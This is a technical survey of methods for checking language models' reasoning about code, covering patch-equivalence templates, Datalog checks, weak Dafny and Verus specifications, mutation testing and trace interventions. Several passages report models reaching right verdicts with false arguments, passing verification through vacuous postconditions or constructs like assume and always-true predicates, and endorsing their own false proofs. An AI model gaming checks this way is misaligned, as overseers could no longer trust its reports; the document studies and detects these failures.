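The definition at the top covers only the repository's tests. If there were no test for total(−7), the right conclusion would be "equivalent", even though the two functions differ for every n below −1. An agent that concludes "equivalent" must also explain why no counterexample exists.

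Agents don't reliably work this way on their own. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) found that agents spontaneously did some reasoning about the code's behaviour in about 67% of their attempts to fix problems in repositories, but not systematically.

Ugare and Chandra's best example comes from Django, a Python web framework. Two patches are meant to fix how it prints the last two digits of years before 1000. Patch 1 calls `format(self.data.year, "04d")` to pad the year to four digits, then keeps the last two. Patch 2 takes the remainder after dividing the year by 100 and pads it to two digits.

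For the year 476, Python's built-in `format` would give "0476", whose last two characters are "76". The second patch also gives "76". Without a template, the agent stopped there and declared the patches equivalent.

With the template, the agent had to trace the test through each patch, so it looked up `format` and found that the same file defines its own `format` function at line 340. Python looks for a name in the module before the built-in functions, so Patch 1 calls Django's version. That version expects a date, and it raises an error when it tries to read the day from the number 476. The test therefore fails with Patch 1 and passes with Patch 2.

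Anyone can check the claim about line 340 by opening the file, but the template doesn't guarantee that an agent will look there. An agent could have written the same wrong assumption about `format` into the trace, and some of the remaining errors in the study were of this kind.

### Results with and without the template

Ugare and Chandra first tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 170 pairs of patches for real bugs. They chose hard cases, such as patches that look alike but give different test results.

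| | No template | Template |
|---|---|---|
| All 170 pairs | 78.2% | 88.8% |
| Equivalent pairs | 78.0% | 93.0% |
| Non-equivalent pairs | 78.6% | 82.9% |
| Average number of steps | 10.1 | 28.2 |

The template nearly halved the errors but took about 2.8 times as many steps. Most of the improvement came from equivalent pairs, where the agent had been counting differences that didn't matter. The gain on non-equivalent pairs, which is the one that matters for catching bad patches, was much smaller.

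The second test used 200 patches written by another agent, half of them correct. The task was to decide whether each patch was equivalent to the developers' own fix.

| Method | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One call, patches only | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| One call, patches and the files they change | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Agent without the template | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Agent with the template | 91.5% | 93.0% |

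A simple measure of text similarity scored 73%, with its threshold tuned on the same patches. Letting Opus explore the repository made almost no difference until it also had the template. These scores depend on having a correct fix to compare with, which a pipeline won't have for a new bug.

The remaining errors had three main causes. The agent assumed what a function did without tracing it, guessed the behaviour of a library function from its name because the source was missing, or noticed a real difference and wrongly dismissed it.

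The template helped less on other tasks. On questions about code, it raised Opus's score from 78.3% to 87.0% but Sonnet's only from 84.2% to 84.8%. In a test on 90 Java bugs, Opus found every faulty line within five guesses for 47.8% of the bugs with the template and 43.3% without it. Sonnet did slightly worse with the template.

### Correct verdicts with false claims

Ugare and Chandra scored only the final yes or no, because checking each step would have required experts. Their results show that agents answer more accurately with the template, but not that the arguments they wrote were true. Part of the gain may simply come from reading more files. (Whether a verdict rests on the argument at all is a separate question, which a later section covers.)

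One of the paper's own examples shows how a careful argument can fail. Asked whether a check in some Python code was necessary, the agent traced five functions, found a case that seemed to need the check, and confidently answered yes. It missed that later code already handled that case. Checking each claim in its argument would not have revealed the omission.

A model can also support a correct verdict with a false claim. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 to compare two versions of a program that computes one row of a fractal image, pixel by pixel. The model correctly judged them equivalent, but it argued that the variables x and y have the same values in both versions whenever the outer loop begins a pass. They can differ at that point, because one version resets them at the end of each pixel and the other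 at the start of the next. In one run, x is 0 in one version and 5 in the other. When the researchers instead asked for a formal proof, in which a checker could test the loop invariant, Opus supplied a correct invariant with three cases.

Across 1,000 attempts by five models, 90.6% of the free-form verdicts were correct, but only 56.4% of the formal proofs passed. That gap somewhat overstates the problem. Every pair in the experiment was equivalent, so a model that tends to answer "equivalent" would do well, and 170 of the 436 failed proofs were in a format the checker couldn't read.

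### Turning an explanation into facts

Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, let the agent explain its answer in ordinary language and check the explanation afterwards. They regard an explanation as correct if it meets two conditions:

- **The claims are true.** What the code does implies what the agent says about it.
- **The claims are enough.** What the agent says implies the property in question.

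To check the explanation mechanically, a language model translates it into Datalog, a logic language made up of facts and rules. In their simplest example, rewritten here in Python, the question is whether the program ever passes anything other than 0 to `output`:

```
1. a = 0
2. d = 2
3. output(d)
4. c = a
5. output(c)
```

The agent's claims become five facts, each ending in a line number:

```
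defZero("a", 1).
defNonZero("d", 2).
outputFn("d", 3).
copy("c", "a", 4).
outputFn("c", 5).
```

The researchers write the rules in advance. With a shortened name, the main ones are:

```
nonZeroOutput(x) :- outputFn(x, l), l1 < l, defNonZero(x, l1).
isUnsafe() :- outputFn(x, _), nonZeroOutput(x).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if". According to the first rule, `x` is a non-zero output if the program gives `x` a non-zero value and passes it to `output` on a later line. The variable `d` meets both conditions, so the Datalog engine derives `isUnsafe`. Another rule carries the value of `a` through the copy on line 4, so `c` counts as zero and does not trigger `isUnsafe`.

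Sistla and colleagues checked only whether the claims are enough to support the conclusion. They left checking the claims against the code for future work. Suppose the model had misread line 2 and written `defZero("d", 2)`. The engine would no longer derive `isUnsafe`, and the program would appear safe. The logic would be valid but start from a false fact, much like the Lean theorem about the wrong version of `slot`.

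In this example, a parser could easily check that line 2 sets d to 2. Checking that a value created in one file reaches line 2538 of another would need a static analyser, and Sistla and colleagues suggest CodeQL.

In a preliminary experiment for *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had a DeepSeek model predict the outputs of 135 short Python programs step by step, then checked 1,257 claims extracted from its reasoning against the programs' structure and traces. None of the 337 claims about structure was false. Among claims about values in a particular run, 3.0% were false on one set of programs and 0.4% on the other, with mistakes such as miscounting a loop's passes. Several false claims appeared in arguments that still reached the right answer.

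These low error rates may not carry over to large repositories. The programs were so easy that the model got nearly every output right, and each fitted comfortably in the prompt.

### How well the extracted facts worked

Sistla and colleagues first tried their method on 20 bugs at Google in which a program used a variable before giving it a value. A tool had already detected each bug while the program was running, so the agent only had to explain the cause. To pass the check, the facts had to name an uninitialised value, a place that used it, and a flow from one to the other.

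The agent explained each of the 20 bugs five times, and human reviewers judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. The check validated only 18 of these, mostly because the translation left out facts in the explanation. Running the translation five times and combining the facts raised this to 36, covering 13 of the bugs. The check never validated an explanation that the reviewers rejected. It validated 27 in one attempt when the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro did the translation.

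Combining facts from several attempts carries a risk because this check tests only whether a suitable chain of facts exists. Extra facts can help an explanation pass but can never make it fail. The formal checks cannot catch a false fact that completes the chain, although Sistla and colleagues expected them to catch any inconsistencies.

In the other test, the agent judged whether the two code fragments in each of 20 pairs were equivalent. It was wrong about eight pairs, and the check caught six of these errors. In all six, the agent had said "equivalent" when the fragments differed. One edit swapped the conditions in `str[i] != 0 && i < len`, and the agent called the two versions the same. The original order reads from memory before checking that the position is valid, which can be a bug, while the new order checks first.

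In another pair, the edit replaced a call to `has_value` with a call to `IsEmpty`, and the agent assumed from the names that they were exact opposites. The check treats functions with different names as different, so it rejected the verdict. Because the check is this conservative, it also rejected three correct verdicts, including one where the edit only rewrote a `switch` statement as a chain of `if` statements.

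In the two cases the check missed, the agent had not retrieved all the relevant code, so it wrongly said that the fragments differed. The facts came from the same incomplete code, so the wrong answers passed the check. The sample is also small, and it favours the method because the researchers chose 15 of the 20 pairs so that the facts could express everything that mattered.

### Software that decides which claims count

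An agent can fill in a template carelessly, or record a failing test and still recommend the patch. *Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this with a system called AgInt. The model chooses what to investigate and submits each claim as a record with fixed fields. Ordinary code outside the model then decides whether to admit the record, how to grade it, and whether the admitted records allow the model's proposed answer.

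The lowest grade for a section of the argument is "open", meaning it has no evidence yet. A "filled" section contains only text. A "cited" section refers to a file and line that exist, and a "witnessed" section is one for which the software ran something and observed the result itself. If the model has recorded that total(−7) fails with the formula, AgInt blocks it from accepting the patch. AgInt also rejects an answer while a required analysis is missing.

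A record can receive the "cited" grade even if its claims are false. For example, it could cite line 340 of the Django file but wrongly describe the function there as Python's built-in `format`. Below the "witnessed" grade, AgInt can ensure that an argument is complete and doesn't contradict its own verdict, but not that its claims are true.

He and colleagues tested whether agents could predict if a patch would pass its tests without running them. The agents had no second patch to compare with, unlike those in Ugare and Chandra's experiments. Half the patches in each benchmark passed, so accepting every patch would score 50%.

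| Model and benchmark | Plain agent | Ugare and Chandra's template | AgInt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, SWE-bench-Live | 69.5% | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| Opus 4.8, DeepSWE | 65.5% | 69.0% | 71.0% |
| GLM-5, SWE-bench-Live | 54.7% | 53.1% | 63.0% |
| GLM-5, DeepSWE | 48.5% | 49.5% | 50.7% |

The template alone made little difference in three of the four rows. AgInt clearly helped GLM-5, an open model, reject many more of the bad patches on SWE-bench-Live. On DeepSWE, GLM-5 did no better than chance with any method. The small differences for Opus may be noise, because He and colleagues ran the plain agent and the template only once each.

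When GLM-5 used AgInt to find faulty lines, most of the improvement came from keeping the records and showing the model what was still missing. With the original template, the model's top five guesses included 71 irrelevant lines on average. Adding the persistent records cut this to about 20, and AgInt's own template and rules for accepting an answer then cut it only to 17. For judging patches, the template and rules mattered more.

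Other evidence supports leaving the final decision to software. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, letting the model overrule the analyser's verdicts led it to dismiss some confirmed bugs and didn't remove any additional false alarms.

AgInt's strongest results come from the "witnessed" grade. For each warning a static analyser gives about Java code, the model writes a small program meant to trigger the bug. AgInt runs the program and confirms the bug only if the failure occurs at the line in the warning. It confirmed 293 of 475 warnings about null values, at an average cost of $3.66 per warning. An agent with an ordinary command line confirmed 253, at an average of $8.83. For resource leaks, AgInt confirmed 62 of 117 warnings and the other agent confirmed 58.

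He and colleagues also tried 142 pairs of buggy and corrected code. AgInt confirmed all 142 bugs and no false ones, even though the model submitted supposed triggers for 138 of the corrected versions. A failed attempt to trigger a bug doesn't show that the code is safe.

For closed libraries, another paper called *Agentic Interpretation* (Mitchell and Wang, 2026) proposes grading each claim by the evidence for and against it. In its example, a program checks a signature on a payment request, and the claim is that the signature covers every field the program later uses. Documentation that doesn't mention a field is weak evidence against the claim, while a direct statement that the signature leaves the field out would be strong evidence. Mitchell and Wang have not yet tested the idea in experiments.

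### When each method is worth its cost

A template is worth trying when running the tests is too slow or difficult and an occasional wrong verdict is acceptable, as when ranking patches for human review. It needs only a prompt, but it can double or triple the number of steps. The benefit varies a lot between models and tasks, so it makes sense to compare the template with a plain prompt on a few dozen cases with known answers.

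Extracted facts take more work, because someone has to design the vocabulary and write the rules. The work is worthwhile when the same kind of question comes up often and has a precise answer, such as whether a program uses uninitialised values. Extracted facts are much less suitable for open-ended questions. They are most useful if a parser or static analyser can compare them with the code. Without that comparison, the check can show that an argument doesn't support its conclusion, but not that the argument is true.

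When there are too many claims to check, claims that the code is safe should be checked first. In their main study, Liu and Gao gave models notes about C and C++ functions, some of them false. False notes that a missing safety check was present lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. False notes that a check was missing did no significant harm, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. Instructions to be more careful didn't reliably help. Checking each note in a separate call and then showing the model which ones were wrong recovered 12 points for one model, but the gain for a second was smaller and not statistically significant.

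A full formal model is worth the effort when a wrong answer would have serious consequences and the relevant code is small. In the equivalence-proof experiment by Wang and colleagues, feedback from a checker raised the share of proofs that passed from 56.4% to about 80%, and to more than 97% for the two strongest models. But the programs were short and written in small languages designed for the experiment. The models also accepted 27 of 411 false claims when they judged their own proofs, so a separate checker is still necessary.

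A pipeline can also combine these methods within one repository. For example, Dafny can prove that `total` returns the right sum when n is not negative, while an agent with a template searches the rest of the code for callers that might pass a negative number.

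## Checking that a stated property is true and strong enough

Dafny accepts a program once it proves that the program meets its postcondition, whether that postcondition determines the result completely or barely restricts it.

Checking the stated property matters more as proofs get easier to produce. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,006 competition problems in Rust, each with a specification for the verifier Verus. GPT-5.5 was the best of ten models at writing the proofs, but Verus accepted its first attempt for only 13.8% of the problems. A few months later, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved the specifications of all 1,007 problems in a slightly earlier version of the benchmark, at a median cost of $1.20 per proof. The two results aren't directly comparable, because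 Opus worked in Lean and could retry after an error, but proving a given specification is no longer the hard part for problems like these.

A code model can make its proof easy by stating a weak property, so a pipeline has to check the property as well as the proof. The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most work, with examples for `total`. In the first four rows, each property is an assertion about the values at the loop test.

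| Check | Example it rejects | Example it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| It parses and runs | `2s == i*(i+1)`, because `2s` is not valid Python | `s == i` |
| It holds on correct runs | `s == i`, which fails at (2,3) | `s <= 10`, if the only test is total(4) |
| A verifier proves it | `s <= 10`, which fails for total(5) | `s == s` |
| It rejects wrong behaviour | `s == s`, which holds for every mutant | `s >= 0`, if the only mutant subtracts i |
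| It refers to the intended specification | A proof with no postcondition | A postcondition that names a predicate that is always true |
| It matches what the user wanted | 2s = n(n+1), if the user wanted to leave out n itself | Depends on the person checking |

### Parsing, running and proving

An interpreter can do the first two checks by running the program with the assertions in it. Whether an assertion holds depends on where it is placed. The equation 2s = i(i+1) holds at the loop test, but between the two lines of the loop body, the program has incremented i and not yet updated s, so the correct equation there is 2s = i(i−1). The checker should also count how often each assertion runs, because an assertion that no test reaches hasn't been checked.

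A verifier checks a property for every input instead of a few. It may reject a true property that isn't inductive, as it does with `s >= 0` on its own, so a failed proof doesn't show that the property is false. A successful proof can also be of little use.

The model may have skipped the proof. Dafny has constructs such as `assume` and `{:axiom}` that make it accept a statement without proving it, and `{:verify false}` turns verification off. The system in *AxDafny* searches the text for these constructs and rejects them. It also checks that every original precondition and postcondition is still there, and uses a second language model to check for subtler tricks, such as a predicate rewritten to be always true. Rejecting new preconditions on the main method also makes sense, because adding `requires n == 0` to `Total` would keep all the old clauses but limit the guarantee to a single input.

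The assumptions may also contradict each other, as in the earlier example with 3^x = 5. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) gives a less obvious case. A search function is specified to return a position strictly between `beg` and `end`, but a caller passes 0 and 1, which have no whole number between them. Dafny uses this impossible guarantee to prove that an element of the list [42, 43] equals 45, and by default it gives no warning.

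A common test for contradictory assumptions is to insert `assert false` at various points in the program. If the verifier can prove one of these assertions, either the assumptions are contradictory or the program never reaches that point.

The property may also leave most of the code unconstrained. In another of Tomb and Joshi's examples, Dafny accepts a binary search with no postcondition. The proof shows that the search stays within the list, but it doesn't constrain what the search returns.

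Tomb and Joshi detect both problems by having the solver report which parts of the program and specification it used in the proof. If the proof didn't use a postcondition, that postcondition was proved vacuously. If the proof didn't use an assignment, either the specification doesn't constrain that line or the program never reaches it. For example, if `Total` had no postcondition or invariant about s, Dafny could verify it without using the line `s := s + i`, because only i affects when the loop ends.

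This takes little extra time because the information comes from a proof that has already succeeded. It is a rough measure, though. With the postcondition `s >= 0`, the proof would use the line `s := s + i`, but many wrong versions of that line would also pass.

### Rejecting wrong behaviour

Mutants test a property more directly. The earlier mutant of `total` adds i to s before increasing i. For total(4), its trace of (i, s) is (0,0), (1,0), (2,1), (3,3), (4,6). The assertion `s >= 0` holds at every step, but 2s = i(i+1) fails after the first pass, where 2s is 0 and i(i+1) is 2.

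A property's mutation score is the share of mutants it rejects. A strong property can still have a low score, because some mutants behave exactly like the original. For example, if we change the loop test from `n > i` to `n != i`, the function gives the same results for every `n >= 0`, so no true property about those runs can reject the mutant.

Such equivalent mutants are common. *MutDafny* (2025) made 118,458 mutants of 794 Dafny programs, and on average a program's specification rejected 82% of its mutants. Of 284 surviving mutants examined by hand, 157 were equivalent to the original program, 77 revealed weak specifications, and 50 were unclear.

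A high score can also be misleading. Suppose `Total` had the weak postcondition `s >= 0` but kept the invariant 2s = i(i+1). Dafny would reject the mutant that adds i too early because it breaks the invariant, even though the postcondition allows every result the mutant returns.

In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) replace the score with evidence that anyone can recheck. They call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for each valid input, and weak if it allows more than one output for some input. To show that a specification is weak, their tool finds a second program that Dafny accepts against the same specification, and an input on which the two programs give different results. For `Total` with the postcondition `s >= 0`, the second program could be `s := 0`. On the input 4, the original program returns 10 and the second returns 0.

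In one real case, a method calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long, but its postcondition requires only that the result is not negative. When the existing rung is at height 463 and the longest allowed step is 1, the original method returns 462, but a version that always returns 0 also passes verification. The benchmark that supplied the method had labelled its specification strong.

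To show that a specification is strong, the tool generates a small method that calls the original method twice with the same input, then checks whether Dafny can prove that the two results are equal. Dafny verifies a call using only the called method's specification, so the proof can't rely on the method's code. If a and b are the results of two calls to `Total` with the same n, the original postcondition gives 2a = n(n+1) and 2b = n(n+1), so a = b and the specification is strong.

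Silva and colleagues examined 3,910 verified methods from two benchmarks and found that 85% of the specifications were weak. In one of the benchmarks, VeriEquivBench, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong in single-method files were weak. People labelled the specifications in the other benchmark, and nearly all their errors were also weak specifications labelled strong.

A weak specification is sometimes appropriate, such as when a method may return any position where a number occurs in a list, so several outputs are correct. A specification can also be strong but wrong. For example, 2s = n(n−1) allows exactly one result s for each n, but not the one we wanted.

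Weak specifications also occur in serious verified systems. The code of IronFleet, a distributed system written in Dafny, made sure each request was carried out exactly once, but the specification didn't require this. Researchers removed that protection with a small patch, and the system still passed verification.

### Turning the check into training data

As an earlier section noted, Le-Anh and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B usually writes assertions that run but seldom ones that reject mutants. Their system, SpecCoder, uses the checks themselves to produce better training examples:

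1. It takes a human-written solution to a programming problem that passes more than 30 tests.
2. A language model suggests plausible one-line bugs for each statement. SpecCoder keeps a mutant only if it passes at least one test and fails at least one. A mutant that passes everything is probably equivalent to the original, and one that fails everything is too broken to be informative.
3. A teacher model adds assertions to the original solution without changing its code.
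4. SpecCoder runs the assertions on the original and on the mutants. It reports any that failed, were never reached or missed a mutant, and the teacher revises them.
5. Once the assertions score high enough, the annotated program becomes a training example.

Each assertion gets two scores:

```
correctness  = tests where the assertion holds every time it runs
               / tests that reach the assertion

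completeness = eligible mutants that make the assertion fail
               / eligible mutants
```

A mutant is eligible if its changed line comes before the assertion and the mutant reaches the assertion when it runs. SpecCoder requires a correctness of 1.0 and a completeness of at least 0.9 for every assertion. If an assertion has no eligible mutants, only its correctness counts, but at least one assertion in each program must have an eligible mutant.

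We can try this on `total` with an assertion at the end of the loop body and three mutants. One subtracts `i`, one adds `i` before increasing it, and one changes the loop test to `n >= i`. SpecCoder drops mutants that pass and fail the same tests as another. The first two are both right only when `n` is 0 or less, so it would keep just one of them. The equation 2s = i(i+1) rejects either one but accepts the mutant with the changed loop test, so its completeness is 0.5. Adding `i <= n` to the assertion raises this to 1.0.

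The example also shows a flaw in dropping duplicates, because two mutants can fail the same tests while producing quite different intermediate values. Here, `s >= 0` rejects the mutant that subtracts `i` but not the other one, so it gets credit only if SpecCoder keeps the first.

Training also includes the mutants. The model learns to annotate a buggy program with the assertions from the correct one, so some of the assertions fail when the buggy program runs. Without such examples, a model might learn to describe what the buggy code does instead of what it should do.

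Le-Anh and colleagues tested the trained models on HumanExec, a set of 150 recent problems from the competition site Codeforces with reference solutions and real users' buggy submissions. The scores before and after training were:

| Model | Assertions that run | Correctness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.83 → 0.90 | 0.28 → 0.44 | 0.17 → 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 0.79 → 1.00 | 0.52 → 0.65 | 0.20 → 0.77 |
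| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.90 → 1.00 | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.26 → 0.68 |

The paper's headline gains of up to 55.8% in correctness and 358.1% in completeness are relative increases for the smallest model, or 16 and 61 percentage points in absolute terms. Completeness improves greatly for all three models, but correctness is still a problem. A pipeline using the 7B model would have to discard many assertions that fail on correct programs, and it could identify them only if it had a correct program to run them on.

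The assertions helped somewhat in judging whether a program was correct. Le-Anh and colleagues scored these judgements with a correlation coefficient that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. With the assertions, the 32B model's score rose from 0.394 to 0.493, a relative gain of 25%. HoarePrompt, which describes the program's state in ordinary language, reached 0.455 with the same base model but used about 45 times as many tokens. With the 7B model, the two methods scored almost the same.

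To repair a program, each model received the assertions that had failed during a failing test. The share of programs fixed at the first attempt rose from 8.9% to 14.0% for the 7B model, from 23.7% to 24.1% for the 14B model and from 26.1% to 28.3% for the 32B model. Each result was less than one percentage point above the best alternative, too small a difference to show that executable assertions help more than other kinds of feedback.

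### An audit of accepted proofs

A pipeline can pass verification without stating any property worth testing. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often this happens. They rebuilt the pipeline of Li and colleagues, which writes Dafny and compiles it to Python, using Claude Opus 4.7 as the language model. They then graded the output at three levels:

1. Dafny accepts the program.
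2. The program contains at least one `ensures` clause, so it has a postcondition.
3. At least one `ensures` clause names a predicate or function from a separate specification file.

Two short examples explain the third level. The task is to return the largest number in a list, and the first example could look like this:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int) {
  result in nums && forall x :: x in nums ==> x <= result
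}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
{
  result := 0;
}
```

The predicate describes the task correctly, but the method never refers to it, so Dafny has no postcondition to prove and accepts the program. The program reaches only the first level.

In the second example, the method does refer to the predicate, but the predicate is too weak:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int) {
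  result >= 0
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
{
  result := 0;
}
```

This reaches the third level, although the method returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7].

Vempaty and colleagues ran the pipeline on three sets of Python problems, with ten samples per problem. In this table, the second and third rows are shares of the programs that Dafny accepted:

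| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Has a postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Postcondition names a specification predicate | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

Vempaty and colleagues give two reasons to be cautious about the fall from 99.1% to 1.9%. The original prompt didn't ask for postconditions, and its worked example has only test cases, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks when the program runs. Opus followed that format, so the result reflects the prompt more than what the model can do. They consider the acceptance rate a bad summary of the pipeline, but they don't consider the pipeline itself defective.

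The other reason is that a good postcondition can fail at the third level. Our Dafny version of `Total` fails because it states `ensures 2 * s == n * (n + 1)` directly instead of naming a predicate. Moving the same formula into a predicate called `SumCorrect` would make it pass without changing what Dafny proves. A predicate that is always true would pass too. The third level therefore checks whether a program follows a convention, and the convention is useful mainly when someone has reviewed the specification file separately.

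The second level gives stronger evidence. About 95% of the accepted HumanEval programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved little more than that they finish without certain run-time errors. We know most of the code was fine only because 92.6% of the samples passed HumanEval's tests.

Even a pipeline designed to state real postconditions can have this problem. Emergence AI's *VCG* describes an internal audit of the company's Dafny pipeline, in which about 27% of the accepted components had postconditions that named nothing in the specification. Vempaty and colleagues, who built the pipeline, caution that this figure can't be checked without the original records. The pipeline now rejects such components automatically, in less than a hundredth of a second each.

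Some programs that passed that check still failed hidden tests. Vempaty and colleagues tested only Rust programs in which every component had an accepted proof and passed the check. Of these, 11.5% failed on MBPP-Rust and 14.8% failed on VeriContest's LeetCode problems. A likely cause is a specification that misses part of the task, but the compiler, the test setup or a time limit could also be responsible. The researchers didn't separate these causes.

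### Running a postcondition on right and wrong outputs

A postcondition is a statement about a program's input and output, so we can often test it without running the program. Xie and colleagues do this with Post2Exe, a tool that turns a Verus postcondition into an ordinary Rust program that returns true or false. They run that Rust program on correct input-output pairs, which it should accept, and on pairs with wrong outputs, which it should reject.

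For `total`, the correct pairs include (0, 0) and (4, 10). Wrong pairs could be (4, 6), (4, 15) and (4, −10), which come from mutants in earlier examples. The postcondition 2s = n(n+1) accepts both correct pairs and rejects all three wrong ones. The weaker postcondition s ≥ 0 would accept two of the wrong pairs, (4, 6) and (4, 15).

The correct outputs come from a solution that the competition site has accepted. For the wrong ones, a language model writes five versions of the solution with different plausible bugs, and a standard tool makes small mechanical changes to the code. If these don't produce enough, the pipeline alters correct outputs directly, for instance by adding 1 to a number or reversing a list. A typical problem has about 270 correct pairs and 2,600 wrong ones.

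Post2Exe found 60 incomplete postconditions in VeriContest, even though experts had reviewed the specifications. One was for a function that returns the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or [−1, −1] if the number isn't there. The postcondition didn't require each position to be either −1 or at least 0, so it accepted [−9, −8]. A reader could easily miss that gap because no reasonable implementation would return such an answer.

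The tool can translate 85% of the benchmark's postconditions. Many of the rest cover infinitely many values, which a program can't check one by one. Two experts reviewed those by hand and found another 13 that were incomplete. Serbanuta and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they rewrote the specifications for their own verifier. The tests could check 658 of the 1,007. An AI agent reviewed the rest, in some cases checking only a sample.

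Preconditions need a different test because they can be too strict as well as too loose. In an example from *VERINA* (2025), a model required k to be smaller than the number of distinct elements in a list, although k may also equal that number. For `Total`, the precondition `n > 0` would be too strict in the same way, because it excludes total(0). Xie and colleagues therefore compare a model's precondition with the reference by trying to prove that each implies the other.

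On this test, models are much worse at writing specifications than at writing code. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems but an adequate specification for only 57.2%. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 95.4% and 27.2%. Part of the gap comes from unfamiliar notation, since syntax errors caused 72% of GPT-5.5's failures and about half of Opus's.

Failures that parse are harder to notice. When Opus had to write the code, specification and proof for the sorted-list problem, it produced a correct binary search, but the postcondition stated only that the result contains two numbers. Verus accepted the proof and the code passed every test, so a pipeline that ran only those two checks would have reported success.

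Vempaty and colleagues' own pipeline also produced cases like this. On VeriContest's LeetCode problems, 1,316 of its samples had verified code that passed the tests, but only 535 of these (41%) also passed the benchmark's full set of checks, which include checks on the precondition and postcondition. The specification was probably at fault in most of the others.

### What the user wanted

All these tests compare a property with something else, such as a reference solution or a list of expected outputs. None of them shows that the comparison covers everything the user cares about, and it can easily leave out speed. In the *AxDafny* experiments, Dafny accepted 127 solutions to easy and medium competition problems, but only 38 passed the original tests after compilation to Python. The other 89 all exceeded the time or memory limit, which wasn't part of the specifications. This was partly because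 Dafny produces slow Python, and partly because some solutions used inefficient algorithms that were easier to verify.

A specification can also fail to match the request. Emergence AI reports that on three of its benchmark test suites, its pipeline's solve rate is 14 to 16 percentage points lower than that of the same model writing Python directly. The company attributes this mainly to specifications that misstate the requirements, so that the pipeline proves the wrong property. It adds that the model may have memorised some of the benchmark solutions, which would help when it writes Python directly.

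More tests and mutants reduce the risk but can't remove it. Suppose the largest input in a test suite for `total` is 1,000. The postcondition "if n ≤ 1000, then 2s = n(n+1)" accepts every correct input-output pair in the suite and rejects every wrong one, yet it allows any result for n = 1001. Any finite suite has the same weakness. A proof that the specification allows only one output would rule out this gap, but it can't show that the output is what the user intended. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that, even after testing and review, they can't guarantee that VeriContest's specifications are free of errors.

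The user who requested `total` might have written "add up the numbers up to n" but meant to leave out n itself. Then total(4) should be 6, and the mutant that adds i too early is the correct program. The postcondition 2s = n(n+1) would still pass the first four checks, and mutation testing would count its rejection of the correct program as a success. The simplest safeguard is to show the user a few concrete results, such as total(4) = 10, before proving anything.

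## Checking that the answer depends on the representation

The direct test of whether an answer depends on a representation is an intervention. But there is often an earlier sign that it doesn't: the model's verdicts are right much more often than the proofs it gives for them.

### Right verdicts without valid proofs

Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, asked models whether C programs terminate. They used all 2,328 termination tasks from SV-COMP 2025, and about a third of those programs can run forever. A model that answered that a program can run forever also had to supply a witness, a graph of program states containing a cycle that the program could repeat endlessly. UAutomizer then checked whether the program could follow that cycle.

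Suppose someone deletes the line `i = i + 1` from `total`. With n = 1, both i and s are 0 at the loop test and still 0 after a pass through the body. The program is back in the same state, so it never stops. The witness is the cycle from the loop test through the body and back.

GPT-5 had an F1 score, which counts both missed cases and false alarms, of 0.97 out of 1 for spotting programs that can run forever. But it gave a valid witness for only 41.4% of the programs it correctly identified. The figures were 0.96 and 40.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 0.80 and 30.6% for Code World Model. GPT-5 made no format errors, and its rejected witnesses were well-formed graphs that didn't describe a real endless run.

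GPT-5 may have reached those verdicts without the proofs. It may also have found the right loop but described it badly in an awkward notation, and some evidence supports this second explanation. On 40 short programs, three other models wrote valid witnesses in 75% to 80% of attempts. When Sultan and colleagues asked for a formula describing the inputs that make the program run forever, the same models got 82% to 87% right. For the damaged version of `total`, the formula is n > 0, and n > 5 would count as wrong because it omits some of those inputs. For some programs a model got the formula right and the graph wrong, and for others the reverse. A gap between verdicts and proofs is therefore a good reason to test whether the verdicts depend on the proofs, but it doesn't measure that dependence.

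### Four interventions

There are four simple ways to test whether a model uses a representation:

1. Delete the representation and ask for the answer directly. If accuracy stays the same, the model didn't need the representation, though it may still use one when it has it.
2. Hide the program, so that the model sees only the representation. If accuracy falls sharply, either the representation leaves something out or the model had been reading the program instead.
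3. Correct a wrong representation. If the model's trace contains a mistake, replace it with the interpreter's trace and ask again. A model that relies on the trace should now give the right answer.
4. Corrupt a right representation and see whether the answer follows the mistake.

To corrupt the trace of total(4), we can change s from 6 to 7 after the third pass, stop the trace there and ask only for the result:

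```
Trace of total(4), written as (i,s) at each loop test:
(0,0), (1,1), (2,3), (3,7)
Write only the value returned.
result:
```

The one remaining pass sets i to 4 and s to 7 + 4, so the edited trace implies 11. A model that answers 10 has bypassed the trace, perhaps by running the program itself or by recognising the sum. Any other answer, such as 12, suggests that the model tried to continue from the trace but made a mistake. These three outcomes are worth counting separately, because a score that only records whether the answer followed the edit treats 10 and 12 alike.

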